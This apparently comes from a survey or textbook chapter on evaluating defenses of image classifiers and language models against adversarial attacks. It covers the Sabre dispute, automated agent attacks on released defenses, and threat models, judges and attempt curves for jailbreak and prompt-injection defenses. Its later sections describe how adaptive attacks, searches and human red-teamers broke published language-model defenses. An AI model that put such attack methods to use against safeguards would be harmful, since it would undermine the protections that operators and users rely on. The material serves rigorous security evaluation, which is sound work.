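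The rule is reasonable, but it hides how often the system still gives a useful answer. If a system labels 200 of 1,000 attacked images correctly, rejects 700 and mislabels 100, an author could report 20% accuracy, 10% error or 90% robustness. *GAT* (2019) therefore defines accuracy and error separately for a classifier that can reject, and notes that they no longer add up to 100%. Reporting the shares of images labeled correctly, rejected and mislabeled removes the ambiguity.

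The burden of rejecting inputs depends on what happens to them next. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that its detectors catch at least 98.8% of adversarial examples on ImageNet, with a false positive rate that stays "under 55%" even at an L2 budget of 1.0. The paper assumes that the operator has a fallback for refused inputs. If the fallback is manual review, a person might have to check half of all harmless images.

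Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of them while rejecting 5% of harmless inputs. It rejects 99 attacks and 495 harmless inputs, so five out of six rejections are mistakes. Language models that refuse harmless requests have a similar problem.

Some authors summarize the whole curve by the area under it (AUC), which equals the chance that a random adversarial example looks more suspicious than a random harmless input. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses AUC as its main measure because it does not depend on a threshold. But an operator has to choose one, and detectors with equal areas can behave very differently:

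- Detector A scores 90% of adversarial examples above every harmless input and the other 10% below every harmless input.
- Detector B scores 10% of harmless inputs above every adversarial example and the other 90% below every adversarial example.

Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.90. If the operator can tolerate rejecting only 1% of harmless inputs, A catches 90% of attacks and B catches none. If the operator can tolerate rejecting 10%, B catches all of them. *A Few Large Shifts* calls results at fixed thresholds critical for understanding the practical trade-off. An author also has to report clean accuracy and detection rate at the same threshold, because nobody can run a system that combines the clean accuracy of a lenient threshold with the detection rate of a strict one.

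### Counting an image as robust only if every attack fails

Evaluators who run several attacks have to combine the results image by image. If two attacks each fool a model on 30 of 100 correctly labeled images, with 10 of those images in common, together they fool it on 50. The robust accuracy to report is then 50%, rather than the 70% measured under either attack alone.

The separate results don't determine the combined one. If the two attacks had broken the same 30 images, the answer would be 70%, and if they had shared none, it would be 40%. An author who publishes only a row of accuracies, one per attack, therefore leaves readers unable to calculate the figure they need. Carlini and colleagues ask for the per-example result, which is

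average over all images x of [ the smallest value of f(a(x)) for any attack a ]

where a(x) is the version of x that attack a produces, and f is 1 if the model labels it correctly and 0 otherwise. In practice, they say, the strongest single attack often comes very close to this figure. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports both. For one defended CIFAR-10 network in its comparison, the strongest single attack left 51.07% accuracy and the per-example combination left 49.73%. The AutoAttack set left 48.10%.

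AutoAttack automatically produces a per-example result. According to *RobustBench*, it runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Skipping the images already broken also saves computation.

Averaging over attacks is a worse mistake than reporting only the strongest. DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses, ranked defenses by their average accuracy across many attacks. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, explained that 60% robustness under this method would mean that an attacker who picks a distance measure at random, then picks one of the attacks designed for it at random, fails 60% of the time. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. Because it used averages, DEEPSEC rated one defense the most secure on CIFAR-10, although earlier attacks had shown it to be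 less accurate than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues under every distance measure.

DEEPSEC also calculated success rates on different sets of images. One attack fooled about 52 of 134 images (39%), and another fooled 163 of 1,000 (16.3%). By success rate, the second attack looked less than half as strong, although it fooled about three times as many images.

In newer fields, averaging over attacks still makes weak defenses look better than they are. *INSEP* (2026) presents a defense against people who edit a language model to remove its refusals, and compares it with rival methods by a combined score for safety and usefulness. When the paper replaced the average harm across attacks with the harm from the worst attack, its own method's score fell by 7%, while that of a rival called LAT fell by 58%. This calculation still uses the same attack for all requests, and an attacker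 who could choose the best attack for each request would do at least as much harm.

### Figures for earlier defenses

A paper that proposes a defense usually compares it with earlier ones. If an earlier defense claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced this to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want new papers to list 80%, because "the original result is wrong." An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure anyone has found for a given threat model is the most accurate.

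A new defense with a true robust accuracy of 30% would look worse than PixelDefend at its published 46% but much better than PixelDefend at the corrected 9%, so a table with the original figures could discourage useful work. Those figures can also make a broken defense look worth building on. Carlini and colleagues report many cases of researchers building on defenses that others had already broken completely.

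The *RobustBench* leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy from any known evaluation. In 2021 the two columns differed very little for the top three CIFAR-10 models. The leading model had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% in its worst known evaluation. The second column matters most for defenses on which a standard attack works poorly.

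A corrected figure has to apply to the same version of the defense and the same threat model. Sabre, the noise filter with the impossible MNIST results, went through at least three versions. After Carlini (2024) broke the original, the developers added a component, but Carlini changed one line of code and brought accuracy below that of the baseline. The developers changed the defense again, and Carlini reduced its accuracy to 0%.

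Even with corrected figures, the comparison is biased toward the new defense, because other researchers may have spent years attacking the old one, while only the developers have attacked the new one. Running the same set of strong attacks on both helps, but researchers may have designed an attack specifically for the old defense and not yet for the new one. A lead of a few points over a well-tested defense is therefore weak evidence of progress.

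### Accuracy that rises under attack

Comparing clean accuracy with reported robust accuracy can reveal a faulty evaluation. The Sabre paper reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so the 94% cannot be robust accuracy. If both numbers are for the same inputs, the model misclassified at least 11 in every 100 before the attack and classified them correctly after it.

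Sabre's developers explained that the defense had removed noise from the inputs and so increased its accuracy. Carlini replied that, in that case, even the function attack(x) = x, which returns the input unchanged, would be a stronger attack than the ones in the paper, because it would leave 83% accuracy instead of 94%.

The developers' explanation may well describe how the filter affected those inputs, but it doesn't support their claim. If an attack makes the model more accurate, either the attack is too weak or the code has a bug, as Sabre's did.

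Per-example reporting prevents robust accuracy from exceeding clean accuracy if the evaluator counts the unaltered image as one of the attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* does this when it calculates combined accuracy. The same rule would have limited Sabre's reported figure to 83%. That would still have been far too high, so a robust accuracy no higher than clean accuracy doesn't prove that the attacks were strong.

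Reported accuracy can also be higher under attack because of what the author counted. A detector may get credit for rejecting attacked inputs, as in *A Few Large Shifts*. An author may also have attacked only the images that the model first labeled correctly. If a model with 83% clean accuracy keeps 94% of its correct answers under attack, its robust accuracy on all test images is 78%. A reader should check for these causes before concluding that the attack failed.

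### Current scores and the trade-off

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares undefended models with all 186 adversarially trained models on the four RobustBench leaderboards for small perturbations. The table lists the most robust model on each leaderboard, with its robust accuracy as estimated by AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best undefended model |
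|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four leading models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. The leaderboards contained nothing newer than 2024, but the top robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had risen by almost nine points since 2021. The leading model's clean accuracy had risen by about one point over the same period.

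If the best undefended models drop to 0% accuracy under attack, and errors on clean and attacked inputs count equally, the leading robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 breaks even when about 7% of inputs are attacked, and the leading robust ImageNet model when about 16% are. Better defenses have improved this trade-off on CIFAR-10 since the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. But if only 1% of inputs are attacked, an operator still needs a reason to treat errors on those inputs as much worse than errors on clean ones.

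Bunzel objects that robustness papers normally report the defended model's clean accuracy without an undefended model's for comparison. A reader who sees 84% can't tell whether the defense lowered accuracy by two points or ten. Defended models' clean accuracy averaged 7.7 to 29.5 points below that of the best undefended model, depending on the leaderboard, and 3.5 to 17.5 points below that of undefended models with the same or a similar design.

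The smaller range is a better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces clean accuracy, since the best undefended models also differ in design and often in training data. The estimate is rough because Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the models. The larger range matters more to someone choosing a model for a product, who can pick the best undefended one.

Developers can often choose how much clean accuracy a method gives up. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) varies the margin, a setting in the DALE training method. Larger margins reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and raised robust accuracy. Very small margins barely reduced clean accuracy but gave much less robustness. If an author compares two methods at one setting each, the difference may therefore come from the settings rather than the methods. Reporting both accuracies at several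 settings avoids this problem.

A better training method can improve both clean and robust accuracy. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) compares a new method with TRADES, an established one. On CIFAR-100 with a large network, the new method's robust accuracy was 1.12 points higher and its clean accuracy 2.54 points higher. Results like this show that older methods could be improved on, but they do not show that the trade-off will disappear. Bunzel found only two cases in which a defended model exceeded the clean accuracy of its undefended counterpart, both by 0.4 points or less.

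*Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks methods by the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. This mean equals the deployment formula with p set to 50%, so the ranking suits an operator who expects half of all inputs to be attacks. In the illustrative example, the defended model's mean is 70% and the undefended model's is 47.5%, although the undefended model makes fewer errors when attacks make up less than 15% of inputs. Bunzel declines to combine the two accuracies because any single score hides information. Authors who want a single score could use the deployment formula with a share of attacks that they state and justify.

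## Releasing code and trained models

Other researchers can check a reported clean or robust accuracy only if they can run the system that produced it. In the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues call releasing source code and trained models one of the most useful ways to ensure that an evaluation is eventually correct. The word "eventually" allows for errors that authors haven't found when they publish.

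### What the guidelines ask for

One reason to release code and trained models is that even careful evaluations can contain subtle but fundamental flaws. The people who overlooked a flaw are unlikely to find it by rereading their own paper, but someone else can run a different attack on the same model.

A paper also often can't describe every detail of a defense, because many conferences limit papers to about eight pages. The AmI paper, for example, never defined beta, a setting that its detection rates turned out to depend on. Carlini and colleagues regard the source code as the "definitive reference" for what a defense does.

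Trained models matter because some groups can't afford to train a large model themselves. Even those who can will usually get slightly different weights, and so a slightly different defense. The guidelines make three specific requests:

- The released code and model should be the ones that the authors evaluated in the paper, apart from small numerical differences that the computing software makes unavoidable.
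- A clear installation guide should list all the other software that the code needs.
- A one-line script should run the full defense on a single input.

The first request rules out releasing a similar model in place of the original. The developers of adversarial logit pairing said their published results came from models they had not released, so nobody outside the team could test those results directly.

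The script is for people who are starting to examine a defense. Developers usually write code to process a whole test set as fast as possible, but an evaluator first needs a simple and correct way to see what the defense does with one image. An evaluator can also use the script to check an attack. For example, if the attack code for PixelDefend skips the purifier by mistake, the script will give different labels from the attack code.

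According to a footnote in the guidelines, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses with missing code than attacking the rebuilt versions. At that ratio, a team that needs one week to attack a released defense needs six weeks for an unreleased one. The result is also less convincing, because the developers can say the attack worked only because the copy was flawed.

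### Sabre and its revisions

Alec Diallo and Paul Patras presented Sabre, the defense that filters noise out of images, at IEEE S&P 2024 and released its code. Sabre's accuracy on MNIST was impossibly high, and its accuracy rose under attack. Both results were signs that the attacks were too weak, but Carlini had to read the code to find out why.

Sabre's evaluation code replaced the filter with a simpler function when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues had done against PixelDefend. But the filter's own gradient was usable, and the substitute made the attack search in the wrong direction. Carlini removed the substitution by editing one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

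The developers replied that their first code release was incomplete and published a new version. The new version included a component, not described in their paper, that rounds the values in each image to a number of decimal places that depends on the perturbation budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the formula in the code rounds every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 at the usual budget of 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so rounding alone would erase most of the attacker's changes. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the same formula rounds to one decimal place.

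Rounding provides little useful gradient, so this time the attack needed a wrapper, which the new evaluation code didn't have. Carlini added one, again by editing one line, and accuracy fell below the baseline's.

Carlini sent the developers this second attack in late March 2024. They answered that their fix was also incomplete and needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. They did not provide code for the adjustment, describe it or point to a description of it in the paper. He emailed them six times in six weeks and then asked the conference's program chairs for help. Several exchanges with the chairs produced no new information, so he published his account on 6 May, two weeks before the conference.

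Three weeks later the developers sent Carlini new code, which differed from the previous version by about 300 lines. The paper did not describe these changes either. Carlini disabled one line during the attack and the defense failed again.

The developers said that the missing details were not fundamental to their method and that a conference paper has limited space. The guidelines accept that a short paper can't contain everything, and rounding may have seemed like routine data preparation. Carlini also grants that researchers can introduce bugs when they clean up code for release. But he points out that the developers' explanation conflicts with their results. The defense had 0% accuracy without the rounding, so the rounding was essential and the paper should have described it. Limited space also can't explain why the first code release left it out.

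The case supports the guidelines' request, because the code let one outsider, Carlini, trace an implausible result to a single line. Without the code, he could have shown that some of the figures were impossible, but probably not what had caused them.

It also shows that releasing code is not enough if the code keeps changing. The published figures are wrong if they came from the first release, and if they came from a later version, the paper describes a different defense from the one its authors tested. A revision that survived every attack would support a claim about the revised system but would not make the original claim true. Authors can avoid this by stating in the paper which version of the code and which file of trained weights produced each result. Code repositories already assign a unique identifier to every saved version.

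### Errors in the attacker's code

Attack papers need checking too, and the guidelines ask researchers to release code for any new attack. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defense that gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. That November, Jie Zhang and three colleagues reported an attack that reduced the defense's accuracy to nearly zero.

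Fort tried to reproduce an attack on multi-resolution self-ensembles, got inconsistent results, and found a bug when he examined the attackers' code, which was in a private repository. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes the bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the changes in each round to 8/255, but it measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes added up across rounds. The largest change was about 16 brightness levels after two rounds and 31 after four, and could reach 160 after 20. The attackers promptly acknowledged the mistake.

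They then joined another group that had been testing the same defense. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports their corrected results at the proper budget. Accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The defense was somewhat stronger than the first attack had suggested but much weaker than its developers had claimed.

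To prevent similar bugs, Zhang and colleagues now save the final adversarial images and test them with a separate script that runs only the original defense. Researchers could also publish these images. A thousand CIFAR-10 images take up about three megabytes, and anyone with the trained model could use them to check the distances and labels without running the attack.

The two sides were still discussing different models. Fort objected that the first attack had targeted a quick demonstration version, and in his own preliminary test a stronger version kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues note that the larger models behind the defense paper's best results, and the code for training them, were not public, so they trained their own models with the official code. The 14% and the 20% can therefore both be correct. The 14% also comes from only 100 images, so its standard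 error is about 3.5 percentage points. If Fort and Lakshminarayanan released the larger models, others could test the best published results directly.

### Code that no longer runs

Published code is of little use to an evaluator who can't get it to run. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected working defenses to test AI agents, language models that can run code and act on the results. They filtered more than 600,000 preprints from the previous ten years down to 211 papers that proposed sufficiently different defenses and had public code. After a few hours of manual effort, they could reproduce only 46 of these, or 22%.

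Most failures were due to outdated software libraries or missing instructions for training a model or installing other software. Carlini, Rando and colleagues stress that they are not calling the other 165 papers wrong. In many cases they couldn't set up a suitable software environment.

The guidelines address two of these problems directly. An installation guide covers the missing software, and a trained model makes the training instructions less important. Old libraries are harder to deal with, because even a complete list helps only while the right versions are still available.

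The 22% is a rough measure of how usable released code is. An evaluator focused on one defense might spend weeks on it and succeed where this team gave up. But some of the defenses' developers helped the team get their code working, so someone with only the public files might have gotten fewer than 46 defenses to work.

### Automated attacks on released defenses

The 46 papers provided 51 implementations, partly because some defenses had been programmed more than once. For each implementation, an agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within a fixed budget. The attack succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. For comparison, the benchmark includes 24 defenses from a Google self-study course, which are known defenses rewritten to be easy to analyze.

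Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added results for newer agents in the July 2025 version of their paper. The table combines results from both versions.

| Attacker | Original research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

Much of the difference between the columns comes from the state of the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could turn only 31 of the 51 research implementations into a function that takes an image and returns scores for each class. It got gradients from 22 of them and successfully attacked 11. One common obstacle was a defense that altered images in ordinary Python code, outside the software that computes gradients. None of the agents in the March version broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, the first version of a machine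 learning library, because they kept calling functions that TensorFlow 1 doesn't have. In an automated test, a defense can therefore look robust merely because its code is old or messy.

Giving the agents the defense paper as well as the code did not help, and sometimes made them perform worse. Carlini, Rando and colleagues explain that the agents usually got stuck before the paper's description would have been useful. They also cite an earlier argument that human attackers learn more from a defense's code than from its paper's imperfect description.

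A successful attack in this benchmark doesn't conclusively break a defense, since the team may have simplified the defense or chosen poor settings. But in the March tests, attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, so even at the highest price, attacking all 51 once would cost less than $200. When Athalye and colleagues did this work by hand, rebuilding the defenses already took most of their time. If an agent can carry out the attack for a few dollars, nearly all the work of checking a defense is getting it to run, which makes a working release more valuable. Agents have also become much better at software work since 2025, so current ones would probably break more of these defenses.

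*Claudini* (2026) had agents invent new attack algorithms for language models. The agents started with more than 30 published attacks and a program that scored each new one. One target was a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page. The best new attack succeeded in every test, while the best earlier automated attack succeeded in 82%. The paper argues that this kind of automated search should be the "minimum bar" for evaluating a defense.

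The experiment depended on public model weights and published attacks. The agents needed the targets' weights because the attacks used gradients. They also did much worse when they started with only one published attack, even though they could search the internet for others. Most of their progress came from combining parts of existing attacks and adjusting the settings.

Automated attacks can also fail, but failure is weaker evidence than success. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically tests defenses against prompt injection. Its attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones against many of the ten defenses tested, though some defenses provided protection. *APEX* (2026), which proposes another prompt injection defense, tried AutoDojo with one language model and found it hardly more successful than the original attacks. The paper therefore left AutoDojo out of its main adaptive tests, and cautions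 that the finding applies only to that attack and model. This is a reasonable way to handle a weak attack, but readers would learn more from stronger attacks on the same defense. Outsiders can easily run those if they have the defense's code.

### Objections and partial remedies

Releasing a defense can help people who want to defeat it. This is a minor concern for most academic image classifiers, because nobody relies on them for protection. It is more serious for a filter that protects a product. Attackers who have the weights can search for weaknesses without any limit on queries.

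Kerckhoffs' principle only partly answers this objection. It requires an operator to evaluate the filter as if attackers knew how it worked, but it does not require the operator to give them the weights. A company can follow the principle in its own tests and still keep the weights private, but outsiders then have to trust the results.

The misuse objection is stronger for attack code. If agents find better attacks when they start with a library of existing ones, criminals can use agents in the same way. But defenders need strong attacks to test their systems, and withholding attack code would make errors like the one Fort found harder to detect. When an attack works on a product in use, researchers can tell the developer first and publish the code after the developer has had time to respond.

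Companies may also keep a defense secret to protect their investment in it, and independent researchers then tend to leave it out of their tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, limits its attack protocol to "open or reproducible" defenses of language model agents. This limit is practical, but it means that independent tests can lower the published figures for open defenses while the figures for secret ones stay the same. Readers who compare the two should treat the secret defense's figures as unverified.

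An operator who won't release the weights can still let evaluators submit inputs and run black-box attacks, though these usually give a looser upper bound on robust accuracy than white-box attacks. Evaluators also need a high query limit. At 1,000 queries per image, a test on 1,000 images takes a million queries, and limits designed to stop attackers would block the evaluator too. The operator has to keep the system unchanged during the test, or the result will apply to a mixture of versions. Even a successful attack may not reveal the cause of the failure. With query access alone, Carlini might have shown that Sabre was weak, but he couldn't have found the misplaced wrapper.

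Giving the code and weights to selected evaluators under a confidentiality agreement lets them test much more thoroughly. Fort found the attackers' bug in a private repository, so an outsider can find an error in code that isn't public. But everyone else then depends on the evaluators' skill and independence. A paper that relies on such a test should name the evaluators, list what they received, and say whether they could publish an unfavorable result without the developer's approval.

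A more ordinary objection is that code is hard to maintain, because libraries change every year and the student who wrote it may have left the field. But the guidelines don't require authors to update their code, and an unchanged copy is better for checking a published claim. Authors can package the code once with the exact library versions it needs, which would have prevented many of the failures that Carlini, Rando and colleagues encountered. AI agents may also become able to repair old code easily. But a repaired defense is a new version, and someone has to check that it behaves like the original. This is much easier if the authors have also published the original system's labels for the test images.

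## Threat models for language model defenses

Defenses for language models mostly address jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which third-party text diverts the model from its user's task. As with image classifiers, a claim that a defense resists either attack needs a threat model. But text has no good equivalent of the perturbation set, so authors have to state several other things instead.

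### Why distance does not limit the attacker

An attack on an image classifier starts from a photo with a known label, and a limit on how much the attacker can change the photo keeps that label correct. Someone who wants a language model's help with a weapon has no original text to stay close to and can write any request, at any length and in any language. With no known input to determine the right response, the evaluator has to judge what the model's answer means.

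Some defenses have a proven bound that holds only for attacks of a particular form. The proof for Erase-and-Check covers harmful requests followed by an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens (words or parts of words) that an attacker adds to the end. The defense deletes tokens one at a time from the end, up to a limit d, and runs a filter on each shortened version. If the suffix has at most d tokens, one of these versions is the bare harmful request, so the defense catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches the bare request. The proof does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

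Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested such defenses with 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources to study jailbreaks that read as ordinary, fluent requests. Changing the number of tokens that Erase-and-Check deleted did not affect the attack success rate on six open-weight models. A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable, flagged none of 3,000 records. Its developers had found that nearly 90% of the suffixes from one automated attack were highly improbable, but fluent requests lack this signal. These failures are more convincing because Pratap and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know which defense is in place.

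Prompt injections can be easier to score. If the injected task is to send an email to a certain address, a program can check whether the model sent it. However, the attacker is just as free to choose the wording.

### What authors have to state

The table lists what replaces the perturbation set, and how each item differs between the two kinds of attack.

| Item | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
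| Forbidden outcome | The harmful requests, and how much help counts as harmful | The injected tasks, such as sending private data to the attacker |
| Judge | The person or model that decides, its instructions, and which texts it sees | Often a program that checks the model's actions |
| Access and knowledge | Weights, output scores or finished text only; what the attacker knows about the defense | The same, and whether the attacker sees how the model reacted |
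| Queries, attempts and turns | Limits on each, and what happens after a refusal | How many texts the attacker may plant, and how often the model reads them |
| Computing budget | Hardware, time or money for the search | The same |
| Text the attacker controls | The user's messages, perhaps also earlier turns and standing instructions | One web page, email, file or tool result |

Queries, attempts and turns are easy to confuse. A query is any message sent to a model while searching for an attack, an attempt is one try that counts toward the result, and a turn is one exchange in a conversation. GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find a suffix of about 20 tokens, normally takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries. An operator who blocks accounts after 100 refusals would stop an attacker from running this search on the live system. The attacker could still run it on a similar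 open model and then need only one attempt on the live system.

Attackers also differ in how much of the text they control. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks for FAR.AI, a safety research organization. Their attackers could write the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model, and invent earlier turns of the conversation, including answers the model never gave. A programmer with direct access to a model can usually do this, but a visitor to a chat website can't, so a jailbreak that works through direct access may not work on the website.

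### Judging success

Changing what the judge is shown can change its verdict on an attack from success to failure. The 2026 *SoK* on prompt security, by Hong, Wu and colleagues, demonstrates this on four sets of about 100 saved answers from one small model. The attack disguises a harmful request as a different task. Hong and colleagues had the standard HarmBench classifier judge each answer twice, and also used a GPT model that was given only the answer.

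| Judge | What it saw besides the answer | Share judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | The attack prompt | 83% to 94% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Nothing | 27% to 61% |
| HarmBench | The original harmful request | 3% to 18% |

The HarmBench classifier may have labeled some answers harmful because of wording in the attack prompt. When given only the original request, it may have failed to flag answers to the disguised version. Hong and colleagues did not compare the judges with human labels, so the correct share is unknown. An author could report anything from 3% to 94% with the same classifier, so "judged by HarmBench" is an inadequate description.

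The definition of harm matters as much as the judge. SecurityWeek reports a dispute over outputs that a researcher attributed to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs did not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A threat model should settle in advance whether outputting public information can count as a successful jailbreak.

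*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, uses a written standard to decide which answers are violations. Judges score each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. On enablement, background knowledge scores 1 and actionable help scores 2. On legitimization, an answer that treats the harmful behavior as acceptable scores 2. In nine of the eleven categories of harm, a 2 on either scale is a violation. General public information therefore isn't a violation by itself, but it can become one if the model handles the request as routine.

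Maple and colleagues checked their automated judge against 859 answers labeled by people. It missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because a judge with them would flag at least 37.9% of any set of answers, and the reported average under attack is only 18.65%. The labeled answers were presumably harder to judge than the benchmark's. Publishing the error rates is good practice, but readers can't use them to correct the results.

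### How success grows with the number of attempts

Suppose a defense stops 99% of attempts, and every attempt has the same independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^k

If each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for ten, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500. Authors could therefore describe the same defense as nearly perfect or useless, depending on whether they allow one attempt or 500.

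Real attempts are not independent, because some targets are harder than others. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* quotes Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. The table compares these figures with two illustrative models. In one, every attempt on every target has a 4.7% chance of success. In the other, 37% of targets are immune, and each attempt on the rest has a 7.5% chance of success.

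| Attempts | All targets equally vulnerable | 37% of targets immune | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The second model fits well, but that doesn't prove that any target is immune. Targets that range gradually from easy to very hard could produce similar figures, in which case the rate would keep rising after 100 attempts. The difference matters to an operator who faces persistent attackers. Authors should therefore report the whole curve, as they do for image budgets, and continue it until it levels off or reaches the limit in the threat model.

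They also need to say whether the attempts are aimed at one target or many. By these figures, someone who can try 100 injections on the same assistant has a 63% chance of breaking in. Someone who sends one injected email to each of 100 users would expect to succeed against about five of them, if the users resemble the test targets.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) provides the broadest evidence so far on what happens when the assumed attacker gets stronger. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions re-evaluated twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

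Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access. The strongest attacker has ordinary white-box access. The second has black-box access with output scores, and can send any input and see the probability the model assigns to each possible output. The weakest sees only the final text. All three have a lot of computing power, so a defense counts as broken even if the attack takes a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

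In most of the attacks, a program repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores them by the target's response, and uses the best to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran versions based on gradients, reinforcement learning, and a search in which a language model suggests changes. For each defense, they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to succeed. They also held a competition with over 500 human participants.

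| Kind of defense | Defenses tested | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

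Against a fixed set of known attacks, the attack success rate was 2% for MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. These measurements may be correct, but they cover only those known attacks, and readers took them as evidence about attackers in general.

The rows are not directly comparable, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each original paper's test. For Data Sentinel, for example, the figure is the accuracy with which the hijacked model performed the attacker's task. The attacks also had different levels of access. The search against the filters received each filter's confidence score, which an operator might not reveal to users.

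Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defense worked. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless substitute task and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. A search that did not take the defense into account succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the design, as Kerckhoffs' principle assumes.

On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants in 100%. The human figure pools many attempts by many people and counts a case as broken if any of them succeeded, so a single attacker would probably do worse. The comparison still shows that authors can't rely on automated attacks alone, and the threat model should state whether human attackers took part. Nasr and colleagues also checked every successful attack by hand, because an optimized attack can fool an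 automated judge as well as the target.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that adaptive evaluation of language model defenses is "strictly *worse*" than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. Many authors reuse fixed lists of known attacks, and others run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to their defense. Nasr and colleagues chose twelve well-known defenses rather than a random sample, so we can't tell from their results how common these habits are. Evaluation has also declined partly because the problem is harder. Image researchers could run projected gradient descent with little compute and expect it to work, while automated attacks on text are slow, compute-intensive and less reliable. This difficulty helps explain the weak evaluations, but it doesn't make the near-zero attack success rates they report any more informative.

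### Three ways of fixing the threat model

Hong and colleagues treat every result as a measurement of five components: the model, the attack, the defense, the data and the judge. Two results are directly comparable only if all five match, including their settings. The study applied this scheme to 11 models, 20 attacks and nine defenses. Some attacks and defenses require access to a model's weights, so not every combination was possible. The study tested the remaining 1,662 combinations, including runs without an attack or a defense, on 100 harmful requests each.

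The records contain details that an average would hide. One attack, which uses a helper model to write its prompts, succeeded on 27% to 61% of requests against the small open model Qwen3-8B, depending on the helper. An attacker who could use all four helpers would have succeeded on 88%. Another small model, Ministral-8B, answered 55.2% of harmful requests when asked directly, but only 24.8% on average when an attack had rewritten them. Sometimes the model failed to understand the rewritten request. An attacker would send the plain request instead, so evaluators should count it as one of the attacks, just as they should count the unaltered image.

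The five components fully describe an experiment, but they don't include a claim about which other attacks the defense should withstand. Hong and colleagues also tested only single-turn attacks, which leaves out attackers who lead a model toward a harmful answer over several messages.

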